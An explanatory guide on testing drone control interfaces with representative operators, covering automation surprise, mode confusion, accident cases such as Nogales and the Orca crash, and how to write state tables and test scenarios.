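# Testing drone control interfaces with representative operators

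## What a drone interface has to do, and why designers misjudge it

A drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board. Many drones fly most of a trip by themselves, along a route that somebody drew on a map beforehand, but people still choose the route, watch the flight and step in when something goes wrong. They do so through a human-machine interface (HMI): the displays, controls, alerts and voice channels through which people and the drone exchange information and commands. The equipment that carries the interface is the control station, which can be anything from a handheld controller to a room of consoles, and the person using it is the operator. (Aviation law often gives the name "operator" to the company that flies the drones. That company is the operating organisation.)

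Testing such an interface means giving people realistic work to do with it and recording where they misread the drone. The participants should be representative operators, meaning people who match the intended users in the skills, training, experience and working conditions that affect performance. The engineer who wrote the software almost never qualifies. A formative test takes place during design, to find faults while there is still time to fix them. A validation test takes place after the design is finished, to judge whether it is acceptable for use.

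### One ordinary flight

Suppose a small fixed-wing drone has to photograph twenty kilometres of power line. Before launch, the operator clicks waypoints onto a map and gives each one a height. Other settings determine how long the drone waits after losing the radio signal before it turns back, how high it flies on the way home, and what battery level is too low. The operator can change these settings but more likely leaves them at their defaults. The drone then takes off automatically and follows the route without anyone steering it. The operator's job is supervisory control, which means setting goals for an automated system, monitoring it and intervening when needed.

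Ten minutes in, a helicopter crosses the area and the operator presses "hold". The drone circles and is now in a different mode. A mode is a state of the system that determines what effect an input or event has. Dragging the next waypoint across the map moves the drone when it is on the route, but during a hold the same drag does nothing until the operator presses "resume".

Then a hill blocks the radio signal. This causes a lost link, a break in the connection during which the drone follows preset behaviour, in this case continuing for thirty seconds and then climbing and heading home. The link comes back after forty seconds. Some drones would now resume the route, but this one keeps heading home until somebody cancels the return. The operator saw a warning icon flicker and vanish, and believes the drone is still on its route, an error known as mode confusion. The operator drags a waypoint,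 sees no effect and drags it again. After about a minute, the operator finds a small label reading "RTL" (return to launch), cancels the return, finishes the job and lands.

The operator lost situation awareness on this flight, even though every component met its specification. Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The operator's workload, roughly the share of a person's attention and effort that the job takes up, went from almost nothing to quite a lot in a few seconds.

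### What the operator loses on the ground

A pilot on board can feel an aircraft turn. In *The unseen hand*, Marchbank interviews Mitchell Bannink, an airline first officer who is also chief remote pilot at the University of Adelaide. Bannink points out that a drone pilot feels no rush of wind in a dive, so designers make up for the missing cue with automation, and operators then rely on automation more. Alan Hobbs, a researcher at San Jose State University and NASA's Ames Research Center, adds turbulence, heavy rain, hail, the smell of smoke and the buffeting of the airframe to the missing cues. An airline pilot senses all of these without a display, but a drone pilot gets only the information that the designer thought to measure and show.

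The operator's view is also limited. The National Academies' *Human-Systems Integration Issues for UASs and Automation Technologies* (2018) (UAS, unmanned aerial system, is the official term for a drone together with its control station) summarises a talk by Mica Endsley, a leading researcher on situation awareness. Endsley described cameras that have a very narrow field of view and often point somewhere other than the direction of flight. The power-line drone's camera, for example, points down at the wires. More cameras and a wider view help, according to the research Endsley cited.

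The radio link adds delay and dropouts. A geostationary satellite sits about 36,000 kilometres up, so sending a command through it and getting a picture back covers some 144,000 kilometres. That takes nearly half a second at the speed of light, before any equipment delay. Operators steering by hand with that much lag tend to overcorrect. A small drone on a direct radio link has much less delay, but its operator may still not know why a click produced no visible change. The command may be on its way, it may have been lost, or it may have reached a drone whose current mode ignores it. A map that has stopped updating also looks much like a map of a drone flying steadily, unless the interface shows how old the data are.

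### Automation surprise

In aviation, the problem of the puzzled supervisor first appeared in airliners. In *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, Wiener (1989) studied crews at two US airlines over three years as they flew the Boeing 757, a highly automated aircraft for its day. The pilots were enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about automation's effect on workload and errors. Wiener heard three questions in these cockpits that the field has used as shorthand ever since: What is it doing? Why is it doing that? What will it do next?

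The same three questions apply to the power-line drone: what is it doing, why, and what will it do next? It is flying home because the link was down for more than thirty seconds, and it will land at the launch point unless somebody cancels. The imagined interface showed the first answer in small print, and the other two were only in the manual.

An automation surprise occurs when automation does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator did expect. Landman (2017) distinguishes surprise, a mismatch between new information and expectations, from startle, the bodily reaction to something sudden or threatening. A drone that drifts gently toward home can surprise its operator without startling them.

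The standard account of the mechanism comes from Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings, who worked on airline cockpits in the 1990s. *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017) sums up this line of work as a three-part pattern: the automation acts without a command from a person just before, the user's mental model of how it works has gaps, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

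A good understanding of the system and good feedback can each compensate for weakness in the other. An operator with a complete model of the system could predict the return to launch from the length of the outage, and would need no feedback. An operator with a poor model but good feedback would see the change announced and learn something from it. When both are weak, the trouble starts when the mode changes, but the operator finds out only later, when the drone's behaviour has become odd enough to notice. On this view, the root of the problem is the coordination between person and machine, rather than careless pilots or overambitious engineers, so testing either the person or the machine alone will tend to miss it.

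Early drone interfaces already made it possible to confuse one control mode with another. Williams (2007), in *An Assessment of Pilot Control Interfaces for Unmanned Aircraft*, inventoried 15 drone control systems from nine manufacturers for the US Federal Aviation Administration. All 15 could follow waypoints, and most also let the pilot use a switch, knob or menu to select lower levels of control, such as commanding a heading or a rate of climb. The worst example in the inventory is the Predator, a military drone. Moving its joystick forward or back normally commands a rate of climb, but in airspeed-hold mode the same movement commands airspeed. The aircraft changes airspeed partly by raising or lowering its nose, so the attitude display moves much as it would after a climb command, and a pilot who has the mode wrong gets feedback that seems to confirm the mistake.

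Williams recommended an interface with no flight modes to select. Operators would probably fly the drone by moving waypoints, and on-screen controls would give them direct access to lower levels of control. This seems right as far as it goes, and it would certainly fix the mode problem with the Predator's joystick. But Williams drew the case for it from research on airliners and did not test a modeless interface against an ordinary one. Nor could such an interface remove every mode. Waypoints alone may be too slow when an air traffic controller wants a new heading at once, which is why Williams expected drones to need lower levels of control as well. A designer also can't remove the difference between a drone that has lost its link and one that has not, only make it obvious to the operator.

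The textbook story may also put too much weight on modes that change by themselves. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, read 558 automation-related incident reports that US airline crews filed in 2012, and found 234 in which the automation had surprised the crew. Only ten of those surprises were classed as unexpected mode changes, though this is somewhat of an undercount because a mode change that ended in a wrong altitude would appear under altitude. In 149 cases, or 64%, the aircraft's speed or path had changed substantially before the crew noticed. Two thirds of the surprises with a traceable cause resulted from something the pilots had done, and about half of those pilots had been trying to follow an air traffic controller's instruction at the time. In many reports, the automation did exactly what the crew had programmed, but the crew thought they had programmed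 something else. Such mistakes may well be a more important concern than self-changing modes for a drone whose operator types in most of the flight before launch. On the design side, Trippe and Mauro recommend a display that shows the programmed and predicted path plainly enough for people to catch their own slips.

### How often it happens to airline pilots

In *Automation surprise*, de Boer and Hurts (2017) surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and found about three surprises per pilot per year, a figure that later papers, including Landman's, tend to rely on. Fewer than one in ten surprises put the aircraft into an undesired state, and only one case involved damage. *Automation surprise* estimates that a pilot has an event serious enough to report once every one to three years. Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex flight modes and on duty periods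 of more than eight hours.

The median pilot in that survey flew 28 flights a month, so three surprises a year is about one in every 110 flights. Watching routine flights is therefore a poor way to find surprises, because a team that watched twenty flights would have roughly a one-in-six chance of seeing even one.

Other surveys asked pilots how far they agreed with a statement, rather than asking for a count. The Bureau of Air Safety Investigation's *Advanced Technology Aircraft Safety Survey Report* (1998) draws on 1,268 questionnaires from airline pilots in the Asia-Pacific region. Sixty-one percent agreed that some things about automation still took them by surprise, and about 11% did not always know which mode the automation was in. (These percentages exclude second officers and pilots of McDonnell Douglas aircraft, because too few of them replied.) Ten of the questions came from Wiener's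 study, and the answers did not differ significantly from those his pilots gave a decade earlier. Hutchins, Holder and Hayward (1999), in *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, repeated 15 of Wiener's questions with 562 Boeing 757 and 767 pilots at another large US airline. Agreement that the automation still surprised them averaged 3.37 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral, slightly lower than among Wiener's pilots. Pilots with more hours in automated aircraft reported less surprise. The two statements that clashed most in the survey were "I always know what mode" and the one about surprises, as the mechanism predicts.

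These figures are for airline crews, and the rates should not be applied to drone operators. An airline crew is two trained professionals aboard an aircraft type they fly every week. A drone operator might be a surveyor with a few days' training and a much simpler machine, and it isn't obvious whether these differences would raise or lower the rate. Low response rates also weaken the surveys. Only about a quarter of the Asia-Pacific questionnaires came back, and about a fifth of Hutchins and colleagues'.

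A subtler problem is that pilots can report only the surprises they noticed. In the Dutch data, 89% of pilots said they had noticed the problem themselves, and none said air traffic control had. But in Trippe and Mauro's incident reports, when an aircraft strayed off course, controllers spotted it before the crew in 63% of cases. Probably the incident files over-represent events that a controller caught, while the survey misses events that nobody in the cockpit noticed. A drone operator has to rely on the screen alone to notice a problem.

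### Why designers don't see it coming

The return to launch would not have surprised the engineer who designed it. That engineer set the thirty-second timer, decided that a restored link should not cancel the return, and can answer all three of Wiener's questions from the "RTL" in the corner of the screen. Much of the state that matters is not on the display, and the designer fills it in from memory without noticing. The designer's own tests make this problem worse, because people test the sequences they had in mind. They check that the drone returns when the link is lost, but not what happens when the link comes back ten seconds too late, while the operator is busy with a helicopter.

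Trying harder to imagine a newcomer doesn't seem to correct designers' misjudgments. In *The Curse of Expertise*, Pamela Hinds (1999) asked people with different amounts of experience to predict how long novices would take to complete a task on a mobile phone. Experts predicted less accurately than people with intermediate experience and tended to underestimate the time. Prompts meant to correct this bias did not help the experts much.

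Designers also know less about their own systems than this suggests. Hutchins and colleagues remark that the full logic of an airliner's automatic flight system is probably too complex even for the engineers who created it, with diagrams that run to dozens of pages, mostly to cover rare conditions. So the designer of a complicated system can't predict everything it will do, but still knows it too well to see the display as a newcomer would.

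The classic evidence on how designers work comes from office computing. In *Designing for Usability*, John Gould and Clayton Lewis (1985) argued for three principles. The first is an early focus on users and their tasks, which means that designers have direct contact with future users before designing the system. The second is empirical measurement, in which intended users do real work with simulations and prototypes while somebody records how they perform. The third is iteration, a repeated cycle of testing and fixing. Gould and Lewis knew that many readers would call these principles obvious, so they asked 447 designers, programmers and other developers to write down the main steps in developing a new system for end users. These people had come to hear talks on human factors (the study of how people work with equipment). About 60% mentioned anything that counted as an early focus on users,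 about 40% mentioned measurement, and about 20% mentioned iteration. The figures for the whole profession were presumably lower, since this audience had come to hear about the subject.

The reasons for the omissions are more useful than the percentages. Some designers believed that careful reasoning or guidelines would settle questions of usability. Some thought that a good designer gets it right the first time, which makes planning for redesign look like an admission of failure. Others saw little point in asking users what they want, because they thought users don't know. (Gould and Lewis would partly agree, which is why their second principle is to have people use the system instead of giving opinions about it.) The survey is forty years old and included no drone designers, so it can't show how drone companies work today. But these beliefs are easy to recognise, and they all lead designers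 to put off testing with real users until the design is too expensive to change.

### Better automation and the people who watch it

Endsley argues that part of the problem grows as automation improves. By Endsley's reading of decades of research, as summarised by the National Academies, adding automation and making it more reliable leaves the people overseeing it less likely to be aware of critical information and less able to take over when they must. The reasoning is roughly that people who check a display a thousand times and find nothing wrong learn to check it less, and that skills fade without use. The cases left for people to handle are also the ones the automation couldn't, so these cases are harder than average and arrive with little warning. In Marchbank's article, Hobbs makes the related point that people monitor badly when little is going on and risk being overwhelmed when an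 emergency interrupts the monotony. Hobbs also wonders whether comfortable chairs and subdued lighting are a mistake in a control station.

Williams describes an experiment that supports part of Endsley's claim. Wiener and colleagues compared how airline crews in an older DC-9 and a more automated MD-88 handled a change of plan in flight. All the crews finished safely, but the MD-88 crews took longer, reported a higher workload and talked twice as much during the abnormal period. Their captains asked questions where the DC-9 captains had given instructions. In this experiment, more automation made an unexpected change harder to handle, but the comparison didn't isolate the effect of reliability, which is the bolder half of Endsley's claim.

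The link between reliability and inattention is also open to dispute. A common explanation is complacency, meaning that people trust reliable automation too much and so neglect it. *Models of Automation Surprise* tests that explanation against the Dutch survey and finds little support for it. After their latest surprise, 59% of the pilots trusted the automation as much as before, and only 38 of 180 named excessive trust or complacency among the causes. The paper favours a different explanation, that the pilots had gaps in their understanding of the system. That reading is generous, because the most common cause the pilots gave was a system malfunction, which the paper counts as misunderstanding on the grounds that such systems rarely fail. People are also poor at recognising their own complacency. Someone testing a drone interface may not need to settle the dispute, because both explanations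 predict trouble when a rare event follows a long quiet period, and a test can include that situation.

Some engineers will reply that if people are bad at taking over, the solution is to build a drone that never needs them to. This is partly right, because operators can't be confused by an interface they don't have to use. Two of the systems in Williams's inventory, the Hunter and the Pioneer, had pilots who landed them by hand from beside the runway, and their makers planned to replace those pilots with automatic landing.

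But automation tends to change people's jobs rather than eliminate them. Someone still has to handle exceptions and tell the drone what to achieve, and a drone that flawlessly carries out the wrong instruction is no better than the airliners in Trippe and Mauro's reports. At the workshop where Endsley spoke, Bill Kaliardos of the Federal Aviation Administration said that any automation is limited by how well it accounts for the wider situation, including things its sensors don't cover. His colleague Kathy Abbott pointed to the US Navy's littoral combat ships, which designers had meant to run with much more automation. The Navy found that it needed more staff than planned, and more senior staff. The standards body ASTM also has a project, *New Practice for UAS Ground Control System Human Factors*, to define minimum requirements for control stations whose crews fly automated drones beyond their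 line of sight.

A person is still responsible for the result. Amy Pritchett of Pennsylvania State University told the same workshop that current designs build in mismatches between a person's authority to act and their responsibility for the outcome. Drone crews need to know the role boundary, which separates what each person and the automation may decide, command or override at a given moment. An operator who will have to explain why the power-line drone came down in a field needs to know during the flight whether pressing "cancel" will have any effect.

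## Writing test scenarios from accidents, modes and roles

A test scenario is a written plan for putting an operator in a particular situation. It sets out who is doing what at the start, which event makes the situation difficult (the trigger), what a competent operator should then do, and what testers must observe for the run to pass. To find sequences the designers haven't considered, a scenario writer can start from past accidents, including those involving other drones with similar control layouts, or list every state the system can be in, including unintended ones.

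### The fuel lever at Nogales

In April 2006 a Predator B, a turboprop drone weighing about 10,000 pounds, was patrolling the Arizona border at night for US Customs and Border Protection. Its control station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot normally sat at the left one and the camera operator at the right, but the crew could use either console for either job, so they had a spare if one failed.

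Each console had a "condition lever" whose effect depended on the console's current job, as Carrigan, Long and colleagues describe in *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*. On the pilot's console, pushing the lever forward let fuel flow to the engine, moving it to the middle cut the fuel off, and pulling it back turned the propeller blades to reduce drag. On the camera console, the same three positions opened, locked and narrowed the camera's iris. Camera operators usually left the lever in the middle.

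In *Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Guzzetti and Schulze (2008) describe what followed, drawing on the investigation by their employer, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The pilot's console locked up, so he switched control to the right-hand console. He skipped the lockup checklist, which included pushing that console's lever forward before the switch. The lever now controlled the engine, and its middle position closed the fuel valve. He could see that the drone was losing height but not why, because the console used the same warning tone for every fault and did not rank its warnings. He couldn't tell whether the second console had locked up as well.

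He then deliberately cut the radio link, expecting the drone to climb and fly its lost-link route. But the drone was now on battery power and had shut down its satellite radio to save electricity. Carrigan and colleagues point out that the automatic engine restart needed that radio. The drone sank out of radio contact and crashed less than 100 yards from a house, injuring nobody. An instructor who should have been in the control station came back after a phone call and saw almost at once that the levers were in the wrong positions. According to Guzzetti and Schulze, the recorded data showed that the second console had been working, and a quick diagnosis should have allowed a restart.

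Most of this had been documented before the accident. In July 2004 the crew of an Altair, a close relative of the Predator B, changed consoles after a malfunction and the engine stopped, apparently because a fuel control on the receiving console was out of position. The crew had enough height to restart it. *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004) described the incident sixteen months before the Nogales accident. The Nogales control station's logbook also recorded nine console lockups in three months, including two before take-off on the day of the accident. Crews had been clearing them by turning the power off and on. From these two documents, a scenario writer could have devised a test in which a console locks up and the pilot moves to the other one, where the lever is in the middle.

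That scenario should also include the pilot's background. He had done most of his drone flying on the older Predator A, whose levers did not need matching when control moved between consoles. He had not completed five of the 32 required training events, and he had no simulator for practising emergencies.

### The climb to 734 feet

In *HIFuzz*, Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues (2024) present a framework for automatically generating tests of human mistakes. They describe an incident with one of their own small drones in spring 2023. A corner of the planned route crossed the geofence, a virtual boundary around the area where the drone may fly. Operators can choose what a drone does at the fence, such as hold its position or return home, but nobody had done so for this flight.

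When the drone hit the fence, it went into stabilized mode, in which it keeps itself level but takes its throttle setting from the stick on the pilot's handheld transmitter. The supervising pilot had accidentally set that stick just above neutral at the start of the flight. This had no effect while the drone was flying itself, but in stabilized mode it made the drone climb. The drone flew north, off its route, and reached 734 feet above the ground, exceeding the legal limit of 400 feet. The pilot lost track of where it was going and was slow to intervene.

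The misplaced stick goes back to the take-off procedure. The flight controller (the onboard computer that keeps the drone stable) would start the motors only if the throttle was fully down. But if a person has to take over in flight with the throttle fully down, the drone drops, so the team had the pilot move the stick to neutral during take-off. This was stressful with several drones taking off at once, and pilots almost always remembered to move the stick but often stopped slightly off centre. Chambers and colleagues call blaming the operator "very shortsighted", and they judged that a reminder wouldn't be enough. They reprogrammed the take-off so that the stick could start in neutral, and designed an alert for a stick that is out of place afterwards.

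At Nogales and on this flight, the operator had a control in a position that was harmless until the mode changed. That suggests a scenario for almost any drone, in which testers put an inactive control in the wrong position, make it active, and measure how long the operator takes to notice.

### The Orca in Warwickshire

The Phoenix Wings Orca is an electric drone that takes off vertically and then flies on wings. On 25 March 2025, a crew was preparing for a demonstration by flying a 39-kilogram Orca back and forth between a farm and a field beside a hospital in Coventry, about one and a half nautical miles apart. These details come from *PW Orca* (2025), by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB).

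The remote pilot sat at a computer some miles away. A safety pilot stood at the hospital with a handheld controller that could steer the drone manually, arm or disarm it, and terminate the flight in an emergency. Arming supplies power to the motors and disarming removes it. Both pilots were supposed to set their controls to "disarm" after each landing and to "arm" before each take-off, agreeing on each change over two-way radio.

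The remote pilot's station had a continuous link to the drone, but the safety pilot's controller had a short-range link that dropped out whenever the drone flew towards the farm. The procedure still applied, so the safety pilot had to keep moving a switch that had no effect while the drone was at the farm.

At 14:25:40 the drone left the hospital on its fifth flight, with the switch on the safety pilot's controller set to "arm". It went out of that controller's range at 14:27:07 and landed at the farm at 14:28:24. It took off again at 14:36:07. Fifty-two seconds later it came back into range, received a "disarm" signal, and almost immediately lost power to its motors. It held its height for a moment, then stalled and fell from 60 metres. It crashed in woodland open to the public, about 250 metres from an outdoor activity centre, but nobody was hurt.

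The safety pilot told investigators that he had not moved the switch during the flight. The AAIB thinks he most likely set it to "disarm" after the landing at the farm, as the procedure required, and that it stayed there. The checklist had no step in which one pilot asks the other to confirm the setting.

The manufacturer had foreseen this situation and designed the drone to ignore a "disarm" signal from a controller that had just come into range, unless the signal then changed to "arm" and back to "disarm". But in November 2024 it released new software with a filter that delayed the controller's signal by 200 milliseconds to remove occasional glitches, and the filter interfered with this protection. The manufacturer had not tested the new software on a flying drone coming into range of a controller set to "disarm". When it ran this test after the accident, the drone disarmed immediately.

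The Orca also carried a parachute, which should open automatically when the drone descends faster than 2,000 feet per minute. This one reached about 3,000, but disarming the drone had disabled the parachute as well. The technical manual mentioned this, without the emphasis it gave to the switch settings. The operating organisation said that it had not appreciated the point and that the manufacturer's training had not covered it. (The parachute might not have worked fully in any case. The drone manufacturer gives 60 metres as the minimum height for it, and the drone would have lost some height before falling fast enough to trigger it. The parachute's own maker gives 40 metres.)

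### A software fault and a coordination fault

A software fault let the drone act on a signal it should have ignored. There was also a coordination fault, because two people had their controls in different positions and neither knew. If the older protection had been working, the drone should have flown on and landed despite the crew's mistake. The faulty software did no harm on the two earlier return flights that afternoon, when the switches matched.

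Different tests would find these two faults. An engineer could find the software fault on a bench with the drone's computer, a controller and no operators. A test with representative operators would show whether crews leave their switches mismatched and whether they notice, but it would expose the software fault only if the simulator ran the actual November 2024 software. In a simulator built from the manual, the protection would work, the drone would land safely, and the testers might never learn that the switch was wrong unless they recorded its position.

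In response to the two faults, the manufacturer released corrected software, and the operating organisation added a step to its flight cards to check that the two pilots' settings match. The parachute, by contrast, behaved as the manual described, but the crew didn't know about this behaviour. The manufacturer has said it is considering a change that would stop anyone disarming the drone manually in flight.

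The manufacturer considered the safety pilot unnecessary. Customers were flying the Orca in eight countries, and only this operating organisation used a safety pilot. The manufacturer argued that a second controller makes the system more complex and that the two pilots' settings can end up different. That is true, and there would have been no mismatch with only one controller. But because the rest of the fleet flew without a second controller, it could have flown for years without exposing the fault.

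Still, the manufacturer supplied the controller as an option, so it had to work. The argument also leaves out the safety pilot's purpose, which was to be near the landing site and able to take over by hand. And even without a safety pilot, the remote pilot's station could still have disarmed the drone in flight and disabled the parachute. The operating organisation is reviewing whether to keep the safety pilot role. Testers could help by running the same scenarios with and without a safety pilot, as long as some are emergencies in which a person on the spot might be useful.

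### Listing the states

A scenario writer could have found the Orca's dangerous sequence without any accident to learn from. The writer would list every combination of whether the switch on the safety pilot's controller is at "arm" or "disarm", whether that controller has a link to the drone, and whether the drone has landed or is flying. There are eight combinations, and for each the writer asks what a crew member could wrongly believe.

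| Safety pilot's switch | Link to that controller | Drone | A belief that could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | Present | Landed | Ground crew: "The motors have no power, so I can walk up to it" |
| Arm | Present | Flying | Safety pilot: "If I disarm it, the parachute will open" |
| Arm | Absent | Landed | Remote pilot: "Both switches are at disarm" |
| Arm | Absent | Flying | Safety pilot: "I can take over now" |
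| Disarm | Present | Landed | Remote pilot: "The safety pilot is ready for take-off" |
| Disarm | Present | Flying | Safety pilot: "Flicking the switch to arm and back is harmless" |
| Disarm | Absent | Landed | Safety pilot: "There's plenty of time before take-off" |
| Disarm | Absent | Flying | Both pilots: "The switch went back to arm after the battery change" |

Most of these beliefs are guesses to be tested. The last one is probably what happened in Warwickshire.

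The next step is to add the transitions. From any of the eight states, somebody can move the switch, the link can drop or return, or the drone can take off or land, which makes 8 × 3 = 24 transitions. The accident flight went through five of them. The link dropped in flight, the drone landed, somebody moved the switch to "disarm", the drone took off, and the link returned. The first three were normal for this crew, but the drone should not have taken off until the switch was back at "arm".

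The transitions matter because the same state can require different behaviour depending on how the drone reached it. For example, a drone may be flying with the link present and the switch at "disarm". The Orca's designers intended the motors to stop if the safety pilot had just moved the switch from "arm" with the drone in range, but intended nothing to happen if the link had just returned with the switch already at "disarm". A tester who checked only the eight states could see the motors stop in the first case, mark the state as passed and never test the second.

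The protection can also cause an accident. Suppose the safety pilot notices that the switch is at "disarm" with the drone overhead, moves it to "arm", then changes their mind and moves it back. This is the sequence the drone requires before it disarms, so by the manufacturer's description it would cut the motors even if the software were working correctly.

Eight states are too few for a real system. Older accidents suggest adding the drone's own estimate of its state, which can be as wrong as a person's. Williams's 2004 summary describes a Fire Scout, a Navy helicopter drone, that was hovering at 500 feet when damaged antennas gave its height as two feet. When commanded to land, it descended two feet, registered a landing and shut off its engine at 498 feet.

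Commands still waiting to be sent also belong on the list. *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents* (Williams, 2006) describes an Army crew whose Shadow drone was damaged when its automatic landing system failed. The crew sent a command to stop the engine, but the drone's broken antenna never received it. When the same crew took control of a second Shadow on its approach, the control station sent it the waiting command, and it crashed too.

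Settings that people outside the crew can change are also easy to forget. A maintenance worker turned off the autopilot of a Hunter, another Army drone, and didn't turn it back on. The pilot who flew the take-off by hand didn't need the autopilot, so didn't notice. The next pilot assumed it was on, and no display showed that it was off. By the time the error became obvious, the Hunter was too low to save.

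Each extra yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states, so five facts give 32 states and 160 transitions, more than anyone will test with operators. It makes sense to start with transitions where somebody could plausibly hold a false belief and the drone then does something irreversible, and to leave the rest to automated tests.

### Who may command what

Several people and the automation can all command the Orca, so a second table is useful. It lists what each can command and when the command will fail.

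| Who | Using what | Can command | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote pilot | Computer ground station, some miles away | The flight itself; disarm (press and hold); terminate | Terminating does nothing once the drone is disarmed |
| Safety pilot | Handheld controller at the hospital | Manual steering; arm; disarm; terminate | Nothing works out of range; terminating does nothing once the drone is disarmed |
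| Pad manager | Handheld controller at the farm | Take-off and landing | Cannot disarm or terminate |
| Automation | On board | Disarm after landing; terminate in a fast descent | Cannot terminate once the drone is disarmed |

Filling in the last column would have prompted someone at the operating organisation to ask about the parachute. The table also shows where ability and permission differ. The organisation's procedure was to terminate the flight in an emergency and disarm only on the ground, but the drone accepted a "disarm" command at any height. When a rule forbids something that the equipment allows, a scenario should put the operator under pressure to do it. Here, that could be an emergency in flight with the "disarm" switch within reach.

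The limits may also depend on the mode, as a crew testing a Malloy T005 found at White Waltham airfield in April 2024. Dent's *Automation Again*, a newsletter from the confidential safety reporting programme CHIRP, retells the AAIB's account. When the pilot selected automatic mode, the drone climbed and veered left. He tried to terminate the flight, but the software was designed to ignore that command from the primary controller in automatic mode. The command worked from the backup controller, and the drone came down on two parked, unoccupied aircraft. The company has since changed the software to accept the command from either controller.

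CHIRP's advisory board thought the pilot should first have switched automatic mode back off, which would probably have made his controller work. The board may be right, but the pilot had only two hours on the type, and the pre-flight briefing had not prepared the crew well for this emergency. A command table with a column for each mode would have shown the problem before take-off. The board also asked for thorough "what if" testing on the ground, because in its experience few programmers write software from the user's point of view.

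### Breaking the job into tasks

The state table shows where a crew can go wrong but gives little detail about the work they are doing at the time. Task analysis adds this detail by breaking the job into small steps and identifying who does each one, what they need to know first, how they find out whether it worked, and what happens if they skip it.

*Identification of Human Factors in Unmanned Aviation via Pilot Incident Reports*, by Hobbs, Cardoza and Null, offers a useful starting list of a drone pilot's tasks, grouped under manage, aviate, navigate and communicate. "Manage" covers planning, making decisions and handing over control. "Aviate" includes monitoring the control station and the radio links as well as the aircraft. "Navigate" includes a task that is easy to overlook, making sure that the lost-link procedure stays appropriate as the flight progresses. Carrigan and colleagues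 report that the pilot at Nogales never raised the altitude of the lost-link route after take-off, and they recommend that the system adjust it automatically so that nobody has to remember. A higher setting might have given the crew more time to regain contact.

For the Orca, the part to analyse is the stop at the farm. The drone lands, both pilots set their controls to "disarm", the pad manager changes the battery, both pilots set their controls to "arm", and the drone takes off. Almost every step gives some sign that it has worked. The pad manager can see the new battery, and the remote pilot has a live link to the drone. But when the safety pilot sets the switch to "arm", nothing happens, because the drone is out of range. The remote pilot can't see the switch and hears about it only by radio. The crew had also already done this step several times that afternoon. A step with no feedback,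 done from habit and checked only by word of mouth, is a good place to put a trigger.

### One scenario written out

Chambers and colleagues specify each of their tests by the mission, the wind, the person's role, the device they are holding, the action they take, and the drone's mode and stage of flight at that moment. This works well for tests where a computer or a prompt tells people what to do. A test of understanding also needs a pass condition and an expected action that participants don't know in advance. Here is how the Orca's transition might look as a scenario.

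| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Situation | The third return trip of the afternoon. The drone is on the ground at the farm, out of range of the safety pilot's controller, with a battery change under way |
| People | A remote pilot and a safety pilot in separate rooms, talking by radio. A tester plays the pad manager |
| Starting settings | Both pilots have just set their controls to "disarm" after landing |
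| Trigger | As the remote pilot begins the take-off checks, a tester playing a passer-by asks the safety pilot a question. If the drone takes off, the link returns 52 seconds later |
| Expected action | The remote pilot asks for the switch position. The safety pilot looks at the switch, reads out its position and sets it to "arm". Only then does the drone take off |
| Pass condition for the crew | No take-off while the two settings differ |
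| Pass condition for the drone | If it does take off with the switch at "disarm", the motors keep running and the parachute stays enabled when the link returns |

Separate pass conditions let the testers distinguish the coordination fault from the software fault. If the crew fails but the drone passes, the testers should still record a failure, because the next software update might remove the protection again. They should also set the pass conditions before the first session, because it is tempting, after watching a crew muddle through, to decide that the performance was acceptable.

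A crew that does everything right on the ground never reaches the part where the link returns, so the testers need a second version that starts in the air, with the switch already at "disarm", to see whether either pilot notices. The expected action for this version is harder to write, because someone has to decide whether the safety pilot should touch the switch at all while the drone is flying. If the design team can't agree on that, they have found a gap in the procedures before any participant arrives.

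### Why "human error" percentages are a poor guide

Accident statistics don't clearly show which scenarios to write first, because the reported share of drone accidents involving human error varies widely between studies. Aviation Today's *Learning from UAV Mishaps* (2005) quotes 17% from a US Defense Department study, 34% to 51% from others, and 60.2% from an Air Force study of 221 military accidents between 1994 and 2003. A later item in Air & Space Forces Magazine gives 83% for Air Force mishaps that were recent at the time, after a decade in which equipment problems had been the main factor. The U.S. Army's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety* reports that equipment failures still cause most Army drone mishaps, although those related to human error have increased significantly.

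Some of this variation is real, since the drones and their crews differ, but much of it probably comes from how causes are counted. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Drone Educational & Safety Articles* (2023) attributes over 30% of the loss-of-control events reported in 2021 to human error, more than to any other factor. El Safany and Bromfield (2025), in *A human factors accident analysis framework for UAV loss of control*, analysed 60 Air Accidents Investigation Branch reports of loss of control from 2015 to 2021 and put operator error at only 6% of causes, against 34% for design and manufacturing. But they counted the first thing that went wrong as the cause and everything after it as a contributory factor, and operator error made up 14% of the contributory factors. Under this rule, a pilot's bad reaction to a failing motor is a contributory factor, though another analyst could reasonably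 call it the cause.

Automating a task also shifts its failures from the operator to the automation. In Williams's 2004 data, human factors played a part in 47% of accidents to the Hunter, which was landed by hand, and 21% of accidents to the Shadow, which landed automatically. The automatic landing system figured in another 25% of the Shadow's accidents. The human-factors share was 28% for the Navy's Pioneer and 67% for the Predator, though the Predator's figure comes from only a dozen or so accidents. Williams didn't calculate a combined figure, judging the interfaces too different for one to make sense.

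Landing errors by the pilot beside the runway accounted for 47% of the human-factors accidents on the Hunter and 68% on the Pioneer. When the drone is flying towards that pilot, left and right on the controller are reversed. These details point designers to specific test scenarios and fixes, which the overall percentage doesn't. An earlier Army study found human error in 18 of 56 accidents and sorted them with the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), a standard scheme that runs from the unsafe act up to the organisation behind it. Williams similarly complained that this revealed nothing about specific design faults.

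The Nogales accident can be read as human error or as a design problem. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist, together with the instructor's absence. Most tables would list this as human error, a category that gives a designer little to act on, but a designer can change the control lever. The same investigators recommended changing the system so that nobody could shut down the engine by accident, and Carrigan and colleagues proposed a lock that blocks the transfer when the controls don't match.

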